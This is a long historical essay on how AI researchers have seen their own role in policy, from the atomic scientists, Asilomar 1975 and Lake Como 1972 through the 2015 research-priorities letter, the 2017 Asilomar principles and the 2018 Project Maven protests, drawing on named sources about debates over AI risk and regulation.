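# How AI researchers' views of their own role in policy shaped safety norms

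## What does it mean for an AI researcher to have a role in policy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build systems that other people have to govern, and for decades they have disagreed about how large a part they should play in governing them. In 2015 a philosopher asked Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, why he did research that he expected governments to abuse. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In 2023 he told the Guardian "I'm not a policy guy", but said he had suddenly become aware of a danger, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. He claimed no expertise in policy on either occasion, but by 2023 he thought the public should hear from him.

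A researcher's policy role is the set of duties and entitlements they believe researchers have in decisions about how to govern a technology. Duties might include warning people or refusing a project, and entitlements might include a seat on the committee that writes the rules. A safety norm is a shared expectation about what AI developers should do to prevent harm, whether or not any law requires it. For example, a company may be expected to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Unlike a policy role, a norm exists only if many people hold it and expect it of each other.

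Six researchers come up often in arguments about the subject. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun (BigDATAwire, 2023), and later won a Nobel Prize. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, spent decades trying to make AI more capable before he began to warn about where that work might lead. LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, is more optimistic about the risks, and Hinton has disagreed with him in public, for instance in a 2025 interview that Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarised. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the Google Brain research group, wants governments to regulate uses of AI but not the underlying technology. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and was one of the earlier senior academics to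 take loss of control over AI seriously. Dario Amodei left the AI company OpenAI to co-found a competitor, Anthropic, which he runs.

### The line between research and its uses

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term boundary work for the way scientists draw and defend the line between science and what lies outside it. He studied what scientists said in public when authority, money or independence was at stake, and found that they drew the line in different places, whereas philosophers had long looked for a fixed criterion. One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when his rivals were clergymen, who called national days of prayer to end a cattle plague. When they were engineers, whose steam engines seemed to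 owe little to laboratories, he presented it as theoretical and worth doing for its own sake.

Scientists who succeed in drawing a line between science and non-science gain authority and jobs, and keep politicians out of their research. They need not be cynical about it. Gieryn accepted that a profession's account of itself can serve its interests and also ease real conflicts between the demands on its members.

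AI researchers have usually drawn a line between discovery and use. A researcher who says that politicians must decide about surveillance shields the laboratory from both blame and interference. But the same line can also support a researcher's claim to be heard. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that he was "just a scientist" who had realised that machines were getting smarter than people, and that he did not have the solutions. He was leaving the remedy to others, but CNN wanted his warning because of his standing as a scientist.

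This line rests on a moral theory called the division of moral labour, which holds scientists responsible for research and society responsible for how people use the results. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) examines the theory carefully in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. He starts with cases where knowledge could serve good or bad ends and the risk of misuse is serious enough that a researcher cannot be sure it is right to continue. Many scientists in that position have denied that they need to think about uses at all, a view Douglas calls scientific isolationism. He distinguishes it from the political claim that the state should leave scientists free. A researcher with the legal right to publish a finding still has to ask whether publishing it is right.

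Douglas finds the strong form of isolationism hard to defend, because nobody accepts the equivalent from an arms manufacturer, whom we expect to think about who is buying, however uncertain the answer. The best argument he finds for a weaker form, which excuses only individual researchers and their groups, is the division of moral labour. A lawyer fights for one client and leaves the justice of the verdict to the court. Scientists could likewise leave the assessment of uses to specialist bodies, which would avoid duplicated work and could judge whole classes of research together. This arrangement works only if those bodies exist and do their job. Douglas points out that research ethics committees generally examine how scientists run a study, such as how they treat its human subjects, and not what someone might later do with the findings. A researcher who says "society decides" therefore needs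 to be able to name the body that assesses how the research might be used.

How many AI researchers hold this view is less clear than its fame suggests. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024 and found signs of both this view and its opposite. Nearly a quarter of the answers about researchers' biggest worry concerned misuse, overuse or other things that users do with AI. Yet two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. The second finding is more direct evidence, since a researcher can fear misuse and still feel responsible for it.

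### Four positions

Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, sorts experts into four ideal types: the pure scientist, the science arbiter who answers factual questions, the honest broker who lays out the available options, and the issue advocate who argues for one of them. A slightly different list fits the history of AI better. It groups arbiters and brokers together as advisers, and adds experts who write rules of their own, as AI researchers have often tried to do.

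The pure scientist studies what is interesting and leaves society to decide how to use the findings. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, took this position after *Time* magazine ran an article about cruise missiles in its science section. He objected that missiles were technology and engineering, and that the use or misuse of knowledge was a matter for "politicians, engineers and technologists". Pielke doubts that anyone stays in this role for long, because the people who pay for research expect it to be relevant to something.

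An adviser supplies facts, and sometimes a list of options, and leaves the choice to whoever holds office. For example, a researcher might tell a parliamentary committee how often a face-recognition system misidentifies people, without saying whether the police should buy it. Pielke thinks committees of advisers do this better than individuals, who seldom see an issue from every side. He also warns about the "stealth issue advocate", an expert who presents a policy they favour as if the science had settled the matter.

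The self-governing professional agrees on rules with colleagues. Self-governance means that a research community or company sets and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference of AI researchers and entrepreneurs that produced 23 voluntary principles for developing AI.

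An advocate calls for a particular law or policy, or criticizes one. Hinton did this on CNN when he called President Trump's effort to prevent AI regulation "crazy", as The Daily Beast reported.

One person can hold several of these positions at once, as Bengio did. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes his focus for most of a career that began in 1986 as "purely scientific". Later in that career he continued his basic research while also helping to launch the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and leading a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. He favoured regulation against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He kept a pure scientist's distance only from the danger that seemed remote to him, losing control of superhuman machines, and he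 now says he was not paying it enough attention. So it often makes little sense to ask about a researcher's policy role without asking which risk the researcher has in mind.

### The atomic scientists

In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser observe that people who worry about a new technology usually cite one of two precedents, the atomic bomb or a 1970s meeting of biologists. AI researchers cite both.

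Chemists in Berlin found the first sign of nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that it might make a weapon. At Columbia University, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed about what caution required. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio retells the disagreement to distinguish the duty of scientists, who should not claim more than they can support, from that of decision-makers, who may have to act on a one-in-ten chance.

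In the spring of 1939, Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission, but the attempt largely collapsed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office of scientific information. Szilard then suggested that authors submit their papers, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones. This scheme was also voluntary. The physicists' partial silence drew attention in the Soviet Union, where Igor Kurchatov noticed that fission papers had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation of his suspicions, and pressed Soviet officials harder to take the matter seriously.

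Real control over the information came with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, though Soviet spies still evaded it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientists, later said that when researchers see something "technically sweet", they pursue it and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded. The New Yorker printed this remark together with Hinton's similar "too sweet". Douglas adds that Oppenheimer seemed only to be describing how scientists behave, but because he was answering moral criticism, he must also have meant that the behaviour was permissible.

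After the war, younger physicists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists and successfully lobbied for civilian control of nuclear technology. Congress took control away from the War Department in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Aidinoff and Kaiser call this a major victory but describe how little it secured. The Act also made whole categories of nuclear knowledge secret by default. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities targeted the Federation and several of its members, and the arms race went ahead despite the scientists' campaign for disarmament.

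Russell takes a different lesson from the same history. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read the remark the next day, was irritated by it, and thought of the chain reaction while out walking. Russell uses the story to warn AI researchers that a breakthrough can come overnight. The story is a good reason to distrust confident statements that something is far off, though one case cannot show how often such surprises happen.

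### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common human gut bacterium. Combining DNA from different organisms produces recombinant DNA, and some biologists feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking colleagues to hold off from certain experiments until they understood the hazards. The committee went further than Szilard, who had asked scientists only to keep their results secret. Researchers complied, in the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

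In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. They agreed to resume recombinant DNA research with physical and biological barriers suited to the risk of each kind of experiment. The US government drew heavily on their recommendations in its June 1976 guidelines for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Much of Asilomar's reputation comes from how easily an official rule can be traced back to the scientists' worry.

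On the evening that officials announced the NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do such research in his city. A review board held open meetings twice a week through the autumn, and the alternative to agreeing on rules was a complete ban. The ordinance that the city council passed in February 1977 went further than the NIH guidelines, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a much larger process, and that the public argument helped create the trust in which the industry grew.

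*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) focuses on the narrowness of the Asilomar agenda. Berg attributed the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Critics object to that focus because it left scientists to decide what counted as a risk and gave the public no say in whether it wanted the technology. At a follow-up meeting twenty-five years later, many of the original organisers agreed with ethicists, lawyers and historians that the model no longer suited the times. Opinion had polarised, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists as judges of their own work.

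The Future of Life Institute nonetheless chose Asilomar for its 2017 conference, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Berg's colleagues had stopped work first and written their rules during the pause, whereas the AI principles from the 2017 conference came six years before the call to stop. The biologists also had a public funder that could attach conditions to its grants. Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, raise their money from investors and customers, so no grant-making agency can bind them in this way.

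### How a belief can become a norm

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues introduce their survey of the field, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by saying that researchers influence AI governance through their work, their advocacy and their choice of employer. Researchers can also influence it through decisions about publication and the internal rules of companies. It is easy to credit researchers with a policy just because it followed something they did. A company that adopts a testing rule after a famous scientist's warning may have been thinking about its customers or a law it expected. The link from Asilomar to the NIH guidelines is unusually firm because officials adopted so much of what the scientists had written.

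Of the ways researchers can influence policy, choosing what to work on needs the least permission. Douglas uses a case from virology to answer researchers' frequent objection that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work. In January 2012, the virologists who had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, along with others in the field, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. Any of them could have broken the agreement, but the pause lasted about a year. The field had few laboratories, and a larger one would have many more people to persuade.

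Withholding publication is more fragile because, as Joliot-Curie showed, one researcher who refuses can make the knowledge available to everyone. The usual tool is pre-publication review, or checking research for possible harms before releasing it.

Employment gives researchers bargaining power when they are scarce. By 2015 technology companies were hiring people with doctorates in AI so quickly that people in the field worried about who would be left in the universities. A specialist who is hard to replace can turn down a project, or resign and explain why, as Hinton did when he left Google in 2023. This power shrinks if the employer finds other people willing to do the job.

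Researchers sometimes get their beliefs written into a company's own rules. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind, DeepMind required that nobody use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to its goal of general AI. Many frontier AI companies now publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards their models need at given levels of capability. Such rules can be stricter than a statute and quicker to write, but the company can usually rewrite them.

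Law is the only way for researchers to bind people who disagree with them. Researchers who pursue legislation give up control of the result, because legislators and officials have their own goals. The physicists who lobbied for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 got civilian control of nuclear technology. Over the next decade, officials used the secrecy system against critics of nuclear policy and often refused to let the critics' lawyers see the evidence.

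## Why did most AI researchers keep policy at a distance before 2018?

A group of AI researchers held a conference about the dangers of their work three years before the biologists met at Asilomar, and concluded that it was too soon to act on them. Prominent researchers were still saying much the same thing more than four decades later. Most of them accepted that AI could do harm, but they thought that the worst harm was a long way off, that nobody yet knew how to prevent it, or that rules would do more damage than they prevented.

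### Lake Como, 1972

In June 1972, ten men met for five days at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who ran machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh University, organised it. John McCarthy, whose 1956 workshop at Dartmouth gave artificial intelligence its name, came as an expert speaker. The only participant with no background in the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie called a "lay assessor". The villa's director, William Olson, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

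The risks they listed are still relevant. They worried that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They thought machine intelligence might supply "aids for political megalomaniacs" and new means of detecting, persuading and coercing citizens. They also feared cut-throat international competition to build it. Michie gave everyone the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would match adult humans, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

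The participants discussed some remedies too. Governments could monitor access to large databases, and researchers could write programs that help people understand other programs. But the statement they signed at the end committed them to nothing. They agreed that important social consequences were becoming apparent, and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls claims of this kind disingenuous, since the group had spent the week speculating. McCarthy himself confidently forecast that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did in 1972. If he was right, waiting was sensible, because the technology would help solve the problems it caused.

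Michie had a more practical reason for caution. In 1971 he had planned a conference on the "social responsibility" of the machine-intelligence researcher, to deal only with threats such as unemployment and military danger. By the time it took place, "responsibility" had become "implications" and the agenda also covered benefits. Meanwhile the mathematician James Lighthill had been preparing a government-backed review of British AI, and Michie knew that it would probably cost him funding. Powell infers that this threat helped change the agenda. The timing is consistent with this, but the evidence is circumstantial, and she accepts that working out each participant's motives will take more research.

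Michie's later behaviour suggests that he cared about more than his grants. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications, tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and proposed an undergraduate course on the subject. Balfour told him the rest of the group showed little support for the study. Michie then looked outside the field, to an Oxford historian and to Shirley Williams, a Labour minister.

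### Weizenbaum and the campaigners

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, thought his colleagues were the wrong people to put in charge of the problem. In a paper that Michie included among the readings for Lake Como, Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers and society ended by recommending the computer scientist as the public's protector. He wanted "human answers" to human questions, and wanted people to ask what computers would do to their idea of themselves.

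Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, was much harsher. He accused AI researchers of failing to question their effect on humanity and called them the "artificial intelligentsia". Several of them responded in reviews. Michie wrote that any scientist who believed, as he did, that reason and technology were on balance forces for good would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy".

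Powell thinks historians have tended to exaggerate the distance between Weizenbaum and his profession by casting him as a lone heretic and his colleagues as complacent. The Lake Como group shared his worries about programs that nobody could understand and about harmful side effects. He and the group differed most over whether to have faith in the research. Michie and McCarthy expected more science to help, whereas Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they could.

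Dissent became more organised in the early 1980s, when computer scientists around Palo Alto founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group opposed the military's growing reliance on computers, especially President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its members argued that nobody could test software of that size well enough to trust it in a war, which let them oppose a policy while speaking strictly as experts. But they were mainly concerned with how armed forces would use computers, so their campaign left open whether AI researchers should accept limits on their own work.

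### The 2009 panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for AI researchers, had given almost no attention to ethics by 2007, according to the New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015). That year its members elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as president. Horvitz had known I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Horvitz thought that even people who found the idea crazy should want to know whether they could prepare for it.

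He appointed a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 names, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became well-known sceptics about AI risk. AAAI asked the panel to consider guidelines for research, as well as policies that might constrain how autonomous systems behave.

The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. That August, its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted more research to define such an explosion and estimate its likelihood, and members broadly supported work on checking how complex systems would behave. But the group that studied loss of control also proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of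 the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and shifting attention to shorter-term problems. Another group raised one of these, the risk that criminals or hostile governments would build malicious software that could learn. The chairs recommended research on all these subjects but proposed no guidelines or laws.

This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense. The chairs contrasted a panel of experts with the "futurists and science-fiction authors" who expected catastrophe or utopia. They also wrote that AI differed from molecular biology, because the biologists of 1975 had faced sudden advances and were observing a moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

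Agreement was less complete than the summary suggests. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that claiming 99 per cent certainty of fifty years' safety "feels like hubris to me". Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, remembered the usual attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman added that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

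### The deep-learning years

Perception began to work because of deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on large amounts of data. From about 2010 these networks broke records in speech recognition, translation and the labelling of photographs. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine much cleverer than people might disregard them in pursuing its goals. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also issued warnings. Journalists then asked the people who built AI what they thought.

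Ng gave the best-known reply while he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared trying to stop AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he argued, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

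The comparison changed as people repeated it. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that by March 2016 Ng was comparing worry about killer robots in general to worry about Mars. In a lecture the next year, Etzioni credited him with saying that work on preventing evil AI was like disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. Ng's interview had been about how to spend his own time, but in Etzioni's version the worriers were holding up everyone else's research, a much stronger claim.

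Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". His main objection was that people confuse intelligence with autonomy. In a 2014 article, excerpted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared an AI that acts for its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations. He added that programs at the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test (ages nine to ten).

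By 2017 Etzioni did want some regulation. Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, told an audience in New Jersey that AI systems should have an off switch and should disclose that they are not human. He said the owner of a self-driving car that crashes should not be able to blame the car. He wanted these rules to cover applications such as cars and toys but not research, because research moved quickly and nobody could say where AI ended and the rest of computing began. He also warned that slowing down would be dangerous for America while China was aiming to lead the world in AI by 2030.

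Yann LeCun signed a call for safety research in 2015. His best-known arguments against regulating research came in the public debates of 2023.

Hinton showed a different attitude in a 2015 conversation with Bostrom at the Royal Society in London, where both had given talks. After his own talk, Bostrom had complained that some people thought controlling AI was hopeless while others assumed the problem would solve itself, so neither camp saw any reason to make an effort. Khatchadourian later heard Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he belonged to the hopeless camp. Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people", Hinton said. He believed that agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

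Bostrom asked his question only after this, and Hinton gave the "too sweet" answer instead of what he called "the usual arguments". Khatchadourian later asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton was resigned to the danger, whereas Ng had dismissed it. His pessimism may help explain why he stayed out of policy, since someone who expects governments to be the ones abusing AI has little reason to ask them for rules.

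Public statements like these come from a handful of famous people, and private conversations are harder to recover. One machine-learning researcher, who was starting out at the time and already feared that AI could cause human extinction, remembers that colleagues had mostly stopped mocking the subject by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own speciality. This is one recollection from someone with a strong view, so it is weak evidence of how common the reaction was.

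### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell was the most prominent AI researcher on the other side. He was speaking publicly about the long-term risk by 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, and in 2014 he co-wrote an article about it with Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark. He was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he was co-author of the standard textbook.

Russell's clearest exchange with the sceptics came in 2016. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent had chosen "more than 25 years". He called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity. Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, that he had given that answer himself. Etzioni had not asked about a threat, but Bostrom had done so in a survey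 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

Russell and Dafoe then argued that a distant danger can still be worth working on. Most experts might place the worst effects of climate change more than 25 years away, but nobody considers that a reason to ignore them. They also described the risk from AI in a way that avoids Etzioni's point about calculators. The risk arises if people give a badly specified goal to a system more intelligent than they are and cannot undo what follows, even if the system has no will of its own. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this problem in 1960.

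Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said time would tell who was right about the rest.

### How well the arguments for distance held up

Researchers who wanted to keep policy at a distance most often said that human-level AI was far off. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "eons away". Etzioni said that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. These were bold statements even in 2015. The median respondent in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050, and Richard Sutton, a leading Canadian computer scientist, gave a 25 per cent chance by 2030.

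Events soon cast doubt on the forecasts. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw, then conceded that human intelligence might be the same kind of thing. Ng had based his forecast partly on translation, which machines still did much worse than people despite having been trained on far more text than any person could read. Etzioni had cited school science tests. By 2023 a single language model could translate well and pass exams much harder than a fourth-grader's. The evidence Ng and Etzioni had offered for a long wait no longer holds, though nobody can yet judge Ng's guess of "hundreds of years" exactly, because people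 still dispute what would count as human-level AI.

Even an accurate forecast of when human-level AI would arrive could not, by itself, have shown that it was safe to wait. That also depended on how long it would take to find a solution to the danger. Bostrom feared that learning to control a superintelligent machine would take longer than building one, and nobody in 2015 could show that he was wrong.

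Some researchers argued more carefully that nobody can design safeguards for a machine nobody can describe. Ng said of evil AI that he did not know "how to productively work on that". Etzioni had once written a short paper on the problem and decided that it was too remote to think about usefully. This argument requires researchers to admit ignorance, but not to predict when such a machine will arrive, and the history partly supports it. The Lake Como group expected intelligence to come from programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Powell notes that researchers largely abandoned that approach for neural networks, and that the harms the group had listed came about through methods it had never considered. Any technical safeguard designed in 1972 would probably have been useless.

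But the group had identified the harms correctly without knowing how future machines would be designed. Several of the remedies researchers proposed don't depend on the design either. Michie recommended auditing computer programs in 1972, and Etzioni's rules on liability and disclosure would apply to almost any system. Ignorance about future machines was a good reason to delay detailed technical standards, but it didn't justify putting off the question of who should be responsible when something goes wrong.

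The fear that regulation would stop useful research also had little to do with timing. Etzioni argued that delay would lead to more deaths, since self-driving cars might prevent many of the more than 30,000 deaths a year on American roads and software might catch hospital errors. Russell and Dafoe thought this beside the point. They wrote that engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity, and that those benefits are no reason to stop the work. Their reply answers people who object to safety research. It is weaker against Etzioni's point that a regulator could not say which research counted as AI, a problem for any law aimed at research. His own alternative, regulating applications, suits a car or a toy, which has a known use that an official can inspect. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose system, which may have uses that its makers never thought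 of.

Finally, many researchers said that present harms mattered more. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, worried much more about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill people, than about a machine deciding to do so on its own. His concern was reasonable then and does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. But it was a poor reason to stay away from policy. Someone who expects mass unemployment should want to talk to governments about it, and Weld himself spoke of the need for guaranteed health care and a basic income.

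Powell criticises the Lake Como researchers for concentrating on machines with human-level intelligence, which gave them a reason to postpone action until such machines were closer. In 2015 many researchers did the opposite, setting those machines aside and pointing to nearer problems. Neither group changed its own research, which suggests that their arguments don't fully explain why they carried on. Researchers also liked the work, as Hinton admitted, and by 2015 companies were paying handsomely for it.

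### The Puerto Rico letter and the Asilomar principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about AI. Tegmark, who hosted it, told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting led to an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January, when it had more than 70 signatories, including Russell, Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni appear on the fuller list in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

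The letter's signatories asked for research and did not ask any government to restrict anything. They wrote that the field had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and recommended more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They listed law as a subject to study, along with economics and philosophy.

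That helps explain how people who disagreed so sharply could all sign. In May 2015, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarised a review by the blogger Scott Alexander of what eminent researchers had said about the risk. Alexander joked that the sceptics and the believers differed only in emphasis, since both opposed panic and bans and both thought a few bright people should start on the problem. He had found real common ground between the two sides, though he had picked researchers with strong public views and so could not speak for the whole profession.

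Within days, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, according to a report at the time by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Academics applied for the grants, though a few years earlier they might not have taken them seriously. Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time AAAI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine. Six years earlier, a panel of the same association had discussed how to reassure the public. The letter was only partly responsible for the change, because Selman and others had already begun to change their minds as deep learning improved. But it gave researchers who wanted to study safety famous signatories to point to and, in some cases, a grant.

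AI researchers usually asked only for research, but weapons were the exception. The Puerto Rico meeting also led to a letter against autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Kumar (2017) reported in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* that the founders and chief executives of about 100 robotics and AI companies called on the United Nations in August 2017 to ban these weapons. AI researchers and executives were evidently willing to ask for laws when the harm came from a specific military use.

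The Future of Life Institute's second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017, produced the 23 voluntary principles. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected existing proposals, condensed them into a list and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. Small groups rewrote the list at the conference, sometimes producing rival versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

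Some of the results departed from the division of moral labour. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions", with a responsibility to shape those implications. A researcher who signed that could no longer say that the uses of AI were entirely society's business. Signatories also agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and to plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, which directly contradicted the sceptics of 2015.

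But wording that nearly everyone can accept, as the 90 per cent rule required, tends to be vague. One principle calls for teams to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", without defining those standards. Another requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves, but does not specify who should impose them. On government, the signatories asked only for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. Blue and Hogan wonder what makes an exchange healthy, given that conflict is a normal part of making policy.

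Weld signed with reservations. As a scientist, he accepted that nobody should assume a limit on AI's abilities, but he complained that the principle seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman machines, which he thought a distraction from larger and nearer problems.

Critics of the biologists' meeting objected that experts set the terms of the debate for everyone else, and Blue and Hogan make the same objection to this invitation-only conference. The public had no part in writing the principles and no way to enforce them, although the principles mention the public often, in passages on privacy, liberty and shared prosperity. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, raised the same problem in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*. He wrote that many of the principles could mean several things, and that unless developers disclosed what their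 systems were for and how they worked, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to choose a reasonable meaning and stick to it.

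## How did researchers begin to set limits on military work and publication?

Signing the Asilomar principles committed a researcher to very little. In the spring of 2018, however, thousands of Google employees objected when they learned that the company was helping the US military analyse drone footage. Over the next two years, other researchers tried to change how the field publishes, so that authors would think about misuse before releasing a paper or a model.

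### Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI on drone video. Google's software picked out objects in low-resolution footage. Diane Greene ran Google's cloud business and was trying to win government customers. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) called the contract limited and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent".

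News of the contract came out in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. They wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. According to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, they argued that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent and that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". The second argument rejects the division of moral labour, under which an engineer could have replied that the Pentagon was responsible for what it did with the footage.

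In May hundreds of academics signed a letter of support organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*. About a dozen Google employees resigned, which Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at the company over a business decision. By then nearly 4,000 people had signed the internal petition, but Google was still defending the work and competing for another large Pentagon contract.

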